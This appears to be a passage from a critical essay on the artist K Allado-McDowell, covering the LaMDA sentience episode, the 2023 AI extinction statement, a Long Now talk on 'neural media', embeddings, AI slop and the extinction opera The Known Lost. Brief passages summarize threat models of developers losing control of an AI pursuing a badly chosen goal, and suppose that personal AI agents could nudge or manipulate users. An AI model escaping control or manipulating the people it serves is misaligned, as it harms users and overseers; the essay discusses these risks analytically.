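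The network view explains much about the Lemoine affair. Early in the transcript Lemoine published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. Its later replies came from that prompt, the model and the millions of people whose writing the model had learned from, so they are poor evidence about whether the machine has an inner life of its own.

Still, Lemoine was asking whether the system could feel anything and whether it deserved protection. Saying that intelligence is distributed doesn't answer that, because something may be intelligent without feeling anything. An ant colony solves problems that no single ant can, but it is unclear whether the colony feels anything. Asking whether a mind is like ours is certainly too narrow, since an octopus is very unlike us and can probably suffer. Allado-McDowell's answer usefully widens the inquiry, but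 somebody deciding how to treat LaMDA would still want to know whether it can suffer.

### Which extinction?

Allado-McDowell told Eid that people's fascination with non-human intelligence at conferences on AI and art "felt very ironic", because plenty of such intelligence already exists. When Eid asked if AI was becoming a species, Allado-McDowell preferred not to answer in a strictly scientific sense, but found it helpful to think about AI through ecological relationships such as interdependence or predation.

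In the interview with McDowell, Allado-McDowell said there was an "almost hysterical" conversation about what AI might do to people, including causing human extinction, while other species were dying out all over the planet. Allado-McDowell wondered why people were so focused on hypothetical extinctions. They said that if AI should be used for one thing, it should be the climate and extinction crisis, which they called "our primary concern".

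Allado-McDowell was right that the crisis is real. They said that much of the animal population had gone in the last 50 years. The best-known figure is that the wildlife populations scientists have studied fell by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. This doesn't mean that 73 percent of animals have disappeared, as Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. If one population falls from 10 animals to 1 and another from 1,000 to 900, the simple average decline is 50 percent, though only about 11 percent of the animals are gone. The real index uses a more elaborate average, but the same caution applies. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports that by July 2026 conservationists had assessed 175,909 species, listed almost 50,000 as threatened and confirmed the extinction of five marsupials.

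None of this makes human extinction less likely, and finding one problem is no reason to stop checking for another. The people who warned about AI in 2023 also made a more careful case than "hysterical" suggests. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and so did climate scientists.

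In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that few people had been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was better to set up institutions before AI caught everyone off guard too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes four ways things could go wrong: terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, companies or armies could race one another into handing decisions over to AI, a careless organization could have an accident, or developers could lose control of a system that pursues a badly chosen goal. One can doubt any of these, but calling them hypothetical is a weak objection, since any disaster that someone prevents also stays hypothetical.

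Allado-McDowell's own evidence lends the warning some support. Humans drove many other species to extinction without hating them, by being more capable and wanting the same land. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas' future now depends on what humans want, and people might end up in the same position. Allado-McDowell urged anyone afraid of AI to look at how humans treat other species. That is good advice, but following it may well make them more afraid. The dose argument also supports the warning, since it implies that people should take the most care where a mistake can't be undone.

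The complaint may instead be about distraction. Critics raised a version of it as soon as the statement appeared. Dylan Baker, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science (*Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that such talk drew attention away from concrete harms, including AI's contribution to "climate collapse" through the resources it consumes. Hendrycks replied, according to PBS, that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" and start addressing future ones too.

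Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the extinction stories did lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This effect did not appear in the third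 and largest experiment.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is less direct evidence about Allado-McDowell's concern, because the present harms in the study were caused by AI, and the decline of a frog population mostly isn't. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

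Allado-McDowell's point is strongest when applied to computing time and grants, because what goes to one project can't go to another, whereas a person can worry about two extinctions at once. They called AI a "cognitive magnifier" and said that if people point it only at themselves, they "will only get more" of themselves. The experts in the 2026 risk study showed a similar focus on people. Their concerns were widely spread, but the five they chose most often (weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, disinformation, the loss of shared reality and dangerous capabilities) are all mainly dangers to people. However, the study asked about the risks of AI, not about the world's problems in general.

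Warnings about extinction are probably not what keeps computers from working on the problems of other species. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such warnings even caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Allado-McDowell's own examples of self-absorbed AI were people trying to be more productive, get more attention on social media and make the perfect viral video. Those are commercial uses, and ending all talk of human extinction would not free any chips from them. The complaint fits the companies that sell AI for these uses better than the people who sign warnings, although in 2023 some people belonged to both groups. The chief executives who signed the statement have a large say in how their companies use their computers, and could give some computing time to other species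 without withdrawing their signatures.

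## The Long Now talk of 2025 and the work on extinction

On 25 February 2025, Allado-McDowell gave a talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Allado-McDowell's *On Neural Media* (2025) is mostly a history of media since the first radio stations. It ends with whales, fungi and a list of extinct species, and with what AI might do if people stopped focusing it on themselves.

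"Neural media" is Allado-McDowell's term for media that run on neural networks and that sense and model their users as well as generate content. They wanted the term to cover brain sensors too, because *Song of the Ambassadors* had combined AI with EEG headsets. Sensing and generating are closely related. For example, engineers ran an image-recognition network backwards to produce "trippysquirrel.jpg", a picture of a squirrel melting into a dog and a slug. The picture leaked from Google in 2015 and spread across the internet. It led to Google's program for artists, which Allado-McDowell led or co-led for eight years.

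Allado-McDowell had introduced the term in the 2023 essay *Designing Neural Media*, which compared AI with only two older kinds of media, broadcast and network. They also discussed it in *K Allado-McDowell on Neural Media*, a 74-minute podcast episode that New Models released to subscribers on 19 March 2024 and to everyone five days after the San Francisco talk.

### Four stages of media

By 2025 Allado-McDowell had added a stage between broadcast and network media, drawing on the historian Fred Turner's book *The Democratic Surround*. In the new version, each kind of media takes 30 years to become dominant and has its own space, content and type of identity.

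| Medium | Growth | Space | Content | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 1920–1950 | Centralized | Programs | Demographic |
| Immersive | 1950–1980 | Distributed | Experiences | Constructed |
| Network | 1980–2010 | Circulatory | Memes | Fractal |
| Neural | 2010–2040 | High-dimensional | Hallucinations | Embedded |

Broadcasters sent the same programs to everyone, and families gathered around the television set. To find out who was watching, the Nielsen company used viewing diaries and a device that recorded when a set was on and to which channel. The resulting audience groups were crude, little more than men, women, children and a few age bands. Broadcasters then made programs for those groups, and in Allado-McDowell's account, viewers came to see themselves as belonging to them.

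Immersive media began as a reaction to this. During the Second World War, the Committee for National Morale, whose members included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, worried that a single voice addressing a mass audience encouraged fascism. (Allado-McDowell said the Roosevelt administration had formed the committee, but it was a private group that advised the government.) The committee's members preferred environments full of images, where each visitor would choose a path and build their own identity. In 1943 the Museum of Modern Art in New York put visitors inside a globe lined with a map of the world's air routes. Allado-McDowell traced the dome from this globe through the hippie communes of the 1960s to virtual reality headsets, which put "the dome" on a person's face, and the Sphere in Las Vegas.

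In network media everyone passes things on, so the things people copy most readily spread furthest. Allado-McDowell calls the resulting identities fractal because people drift through ever smaller online groups, become radicalized and sometimes switch sides. Neural media add a system that locates each person in a statistical model and generates content to match.

Allado-McDowell called all this "a kind of artificial framework", and the dates are its most artificial part. In 1950, when television was supposedly dominant, about 9 percent of American households had a set. In 1980, when immersive media should have taken over, Americans were still watching television. The starting points are also flexible. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt built on it with the perceptron in the late 1950s. (In the talk Allado-McDowell credited the perceptron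 to Alan Turing, who had proposed a different design.) Counting thirty years from the perceptron would have made neural media dominant by the late 1980s. The notes to the New Models episode date the rise of neural media to the mid-2010s, which would move the halfway point from 2025 to about 2030.

The chronology matters because Allado-McDowell's sense of urgency depends on our being halfway through it, while people can still change the medium. A better reason to act early is that companies, schools and courts are still deciding how to use AI, which would be true under any chronology. The history is more convincing about measurement. From viewing diaries to web analytics to AI, media companies have learned more about each member of the audience, and learned it faster.

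### Embeddings and identity

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model places a word, image or person in relation to others. Suppose an insurer gave each driver two numbers, one for hard braking and one for driving at night. The distance between drivers *a* and *b* would be

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²]

Ana, at (2, 1), is 1 unit from Ben, at (3, 1), and about 9.2 units from Carla, at (9, 7). A model would therefore estimate Ana's risk from Ben's record rather than Carla's. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A model learns these numbers from data, and they seldom have simple meanings. Allado-McDowell repeated a joke attributed to Geoffrey Hinton that researchers cope with 17 dimensions by looking at a cube and shouting "17" at it.

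Long Now (2025) also published Allado-McDowell's essay *Am I Slop? Am I Agentic? Am I Earth?*, which gives fuller examples. A credit system reduces a borrower's history to one number, which can decide whether they get a home. A car's computers report how someone drives, and the insurer sets the price accordingly. On dating apps, people describe themselves as being in the top 20 percent for height. In the talk, Allado-McDowell added fitness trackers such as the Oura ring, which show wearers how they compare with more and less active people. A wearer who follows the advice comes to resemble the device's model of a healthy person.

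Only some of this is new. Lenders and insurers scored people long before deep learning, and an ordinary formula can produce a credit score without an embedding. The credit example is also more about what happens to people than how they see themselves, since a refused mortgage hurts applicants just as much if they have never identified with their score. The essay's other examples of statistical identity include Myers-Briggs personality types and astrology, which suggests that people enjoyed belonging to 2 percent of the population well before neural networks could classify them.

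The fitness tracker is a better example, because the wearer sees the measurement, changes in response and gets measured again. A social media feed can create the same loop without showing anyone the measurement. Embeddings add this loop to older ways of sorting people, and Allado-McDowell is right that it could change how people see themselves. How much it does so is unclear, and their examples illustrate the effect without measuring it.

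### Slop and the bell curve

AI slop is low-quality generated content made in bulk. Allado-McDowell showed the audience examples from Facebook, with garbled details, extra shoes and absurdly large piles of babies. The artist traced both the look and the politics of slop to the peak of a bell curve. Someone asks a cheap model for a picture and takes the first result, which is roughly the most likely one. The pictures also tend to be militaristic and to present large families favorably, views that Allado-McDowell placed at the middle of American opinion.

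The technical part of this argument concerns variational autoencoders, an early type of image generator. These models compress each picture into a list of numbers, and training pushes the lists towards a bell curve so that a new list, picked at random, will probably decode into a plausible picture. In the essay, Allado-McDowell attributes the look of early GAN art to this, but GANs are a different type of model.

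Points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions also almost never land near the peak, unlike points drawn from the familiar one-dimensional curve. If a program draws 512 numbers from a standard bell curve, the resulting point will almost always lie between 20 and 25 units from the center, because hundreds of small departures from the average add up (√512 is about 22.6). Allado-McDowell's emphasis on high dimensions therefore counts against the explanation. So do the melted hands, since an average hand has five fingers and a six-fingered one is a mistake.

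The essay rightly calls the peak "metaphorical" for language models, since words such as "cat" and "Tuesday" have no average. After only its basic training, a model run at a temperature of 1 picks unusual words at about the rate it learned in training, and its output can be very strange, as Allado-McDowell knew from GPT-3. Chatbots are blander, probably in large part because of the later training on people's ratings that Allado-McDowell had mentioned in Berlin. As an example of this sameness, a footnote to the essay notes that leading models all choose roughly the same shade of blue when people ask for their favorite color.

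Allado-McDowell moved from average pictures to average politics by analogy, and offered no survey or experiment to support the step. Spammers choose the subjects of the pictures, and Facebook's ranking system determines who sees them. An image can do well because it annoys or baffles people. Allado-McDowell admitted not understanding who the pictures were for, and suggested in the essay that their largest audience might be bots. If so, the pictures reveal little about the American middle.

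The essay also gives a plainer explanation of slop, comparing it to fast-casual food bowls and mass-market action movies, which companies design to please as many people as possible. This explains a lot of bland content without relying on a bell curve inside the model. It also leaves room for artists. Allado-McDowell told the Long Now audience that part of an artist's job is to refine slop or put it "into the right container".

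### A coordination problem

After the talk, Patrick Dowd, Long Now's board president, asked how people should live with neural media. Allado-McDowell compared neural media to an ecosystem, where whatever is sensing you may be a friend or a predator. They advised noticing how the systems perceive you and being clear about your own motives, because a system that adapts to you can also nudge you.

The advice is good, but it works least well against the most successful manipulation, because someone whose wishes a system has already changed will still feel sure of them. In the essay, Allado-McDowell comes close to conceding this, writing that people surrounded by AI agents "can never be sure of their own motivations". Allado-McDowell expected companies to sell personal agents that know a user's history and act on the user's behalf. That knowledge could help an agent turn bland output into something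 relevant, but it would also make the agent better at manipulation. Writing down what they want before opening the app would help users, though less than if the agent's maker earned nothing by changing their minds.

Allado-McDowell also worried that companies were setting aside their sustainability goals because of AI, and that the market had turned fairly cautious work into an arms race for domination. The first claim was a little too strong in the case of Google, which had reported in 2024 that its emissions were 48 percent higher than in 2019, partly because of data centers, but still had a target of net zero by 2030. The race was real, and Anthropic, one of the competitors, was the lead sponsor of that year's Long Now Talks.

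Allado-McDowell argued that because computing uses so many resources, people have to decide what it is for. They described the choice as one between an "infinite black hole TikTok at the end of time" and a better understanding of nature, and concluded, "It's not an information problem, it's a coordination problem."

This is in tension with Allado-McDowell's main hope, training AI on other species and on the Earth itself, because such training would mostly produce information. In the essay, they answer that people who saw themselves as one species among many in such a model might begin to act differently. Perhaps they would, but there is better evidence for a less spiritual route. Satellite alerts showed Brazilian officials where people were clearing forest, and helped them cut deforestation in the Amazon by about 80 percent between 2004 and 2012. By 2021, deforestation had nearly tripled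 from that low under a government less interested in enforcement, although the satellites were still working. The information made coordination easier for officials who wanted it but had little effect on the others.

Allado-McDowell's examples included NASA's models of the Earth and SPUN, a group that maps underground fungal networks. They also mentioned efforts to give forests legal rights in Ecuador, where the Constitutional Court had used the rights of nature to protect a cloud forest from mining in 2021. The essay acknowledges the danger that a complete model of the Earth could lead to "total capture" of it. A map of rare animals, for example, can help poachers as well as rangers.

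Allado-McDowell's example for whales was Project CETI, which studies sperm whales (the transcript has "Project SETI"). Allado-McDowell said the project planned to collect recordings and then apply machine learning to them. In 2024 researchers with the project reported that the whales' click patterns vary in rhythm, tempo and subtler features, and combine in more ways than biologists had realized. They described how the sounds are built, which is a necessary step towards translating them, but a translation was still a long way off.

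Allado-McDowell cited Google's Co-Scientist as a sign of what AI could do for science, saying it had taken 48 hours to find a hypothesis that took people ten years. The case involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the team's unpublished explanation first among its suggestions. But the team had spent much of the decade on experiments to show that the explanation was correct, which Co-Scientist did not do, and its input included a 2023 paper by the team with an important clue. Finding the right idea in two days is still impressive, but in whale biology the slow part may be getting the recordings.

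### Biodiversity as intelligence

Dowd asked how this connected with Allado-McDowell's interest in extinction. They replied that any animal is "the physical embodiment of a kind of intelligence", which evolution built over millions of years and through a great many deaths. Birds can sense magnetic fields, and spiders can use electric fields to take off. They said that anyone who wanted to maximize intelligence on Earth would concentrate on biodiversity, because AI is a poor replacement for all these forms of intelligence.

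The argument depends on a broad meaning of "intelligence". AI companies mostly mean the ability to solve new problems, which a spider may lack even if it floats very well. Someone who wants more of that ability could accept everything Allado-McDowell said about spiders and still keep buying AI chips. It also isn't obvious that people should maximize intelligence in the broad sense, since it includes the detailed knowledge of caterpillars embodied in a parasitic wasp, whose young eat them alive.

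The argument is stronger without the word. Living things contain solutions that no one has thought of, and extinction can destroy them before anyone finds them. A bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone supplied the heat-resistant enzyme that made it practical to copy DNA in laboratories, and nobody studying the bacterium in the 1960s could have known how useful it would be. An AI might help find such solutions, but it needs something to examine.

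Allado-McDowell said that these thoughts had been "really debilitating" for them as an artist. It seemed wrong to play with artificial intelligence while so much natural intelligence was disappearing. Even learning about extinction frightened them, so they and a research assistant decided to collect the name of every extinct species on record. The list looked long at first, but it began to look like nothing when Allado-McDowell thought about how long life has existed and how little of it has left fossils. They found this liberating, and it made them want to make art again.

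### *The Known Lost*

The list became the libretto of an opera, *The Known Lost*, and was used in an exhibition at the Swiss Institute in New York from 7 May to 7 September 2025. Allado-McDowell had spoken of 200,000 names, but Swiss Institute's *Poems of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the exact figure as 180,285. Visitors stood at a microphone and read or sang names such as *Zuberia zuberi* over a score by Derrick Skye. At three seconds a name, a full performance would take more than six days and nights.

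Seven cloth backdrops hung around them, with pictures of a monument that Allado-McDowell hopes to build in an abandoned quarry, with every name carved into the rock. They made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The type designer Jeremy Mickel would use dead alphabets and animal-like letters on the monument to show each species' family and its place in the fossil record. People thousands of years from now could see that their ancestors had known what was here.

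Cornelius (2025) reported in The New York Times that scientists estimate 5 to 50 billion species have existed and about 99 percent of them are extinct. By those figures, the books in the gallery named between one in 27,000 and one in 275,000 extinct species.

Allado-McDowell told Cornelius that thinking in deep time had taken them from "vague dread" to humility. They said extinction was not always sad, because it had cleared the way for new forms of life, and that they had taken "great pains" to keep the work from feeling mournful. They are right about the biology, but it offers limited comfort, because recovery from the worst mass extinctions took millions of years and people now threaten around a million species, according to a United Nations report that Cornelius cites. Allado-McDowell saw the risk of using deep time as an excuse. They said one could conclude that nothing matters because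 time is so long, or that everything one does matters because it adds to a long process. Since deep time is consistent with both conclusions, protecting a frog requires some other reason.

When the exhibition opened, Allado-McDowell discussed its purpose with Dazed magazine, saying that "there's a trauma involved in decentering the human", like the shock of learning that the Earth is not the center of the universe (Waite, 2025, *‘Decenter the human’*). They said chatbots cause some of that trauma, which recalls the "ontological shock" of their Berlin essay. Waite also raised an objection from commenters under Björk's posts about a similar work, that ecological art shouldn't use AI. "I'm as much a critic as anybody, because I'm very close to it," Allado-McDowell replied, adding that they wanted to find out how a toxin might become healing. Generating seven pictures uses little electricity,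 but it is harder to say why this memorial needed AI, since the names came from paleontologists' databases and a painter could have painted the quarry.

The critic Brian Droitcour was moved by the result but described it differently in *Cognitive Technologies* (2025), finding that melancholy "permeates" the work despite Allado-McDowell's efforts. Droitcour also compared it with an exhibition by the French artist Pierre Huyghe, whose installations made visitors feel like a small part of a system that wasn't built for them, whereas Allado-McDowell "keeps the human at the center". This is a fair description of a work in which people sing Latin names that other people invented, in front of pictures of a monument for future people to read. It is hard to see how a memorial to extinct species could avoid this, since only people can attend.

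Allado-McDowell took part in an afternoon of AI poetry at the Swiss Institute that July, with the poet Charles Bernstein and the artists Davide Balula and Rindon Johnson. The Contemporary Art Library lists them in a group exhibition in Hedehusene, Denmark, from October 2025 to January 2026.

Allado-McDowell has planned a second act of the opera, in which performers will add a name to the monument whenever another species dies out. They told Cornelius that broadcasting the ceremony could raise awareness as well as being a meaningful ritual. Biologists often wait decades before declaring a species extinct, in case somebody sees one again, so the performers will usually add a name long after the species has died out.
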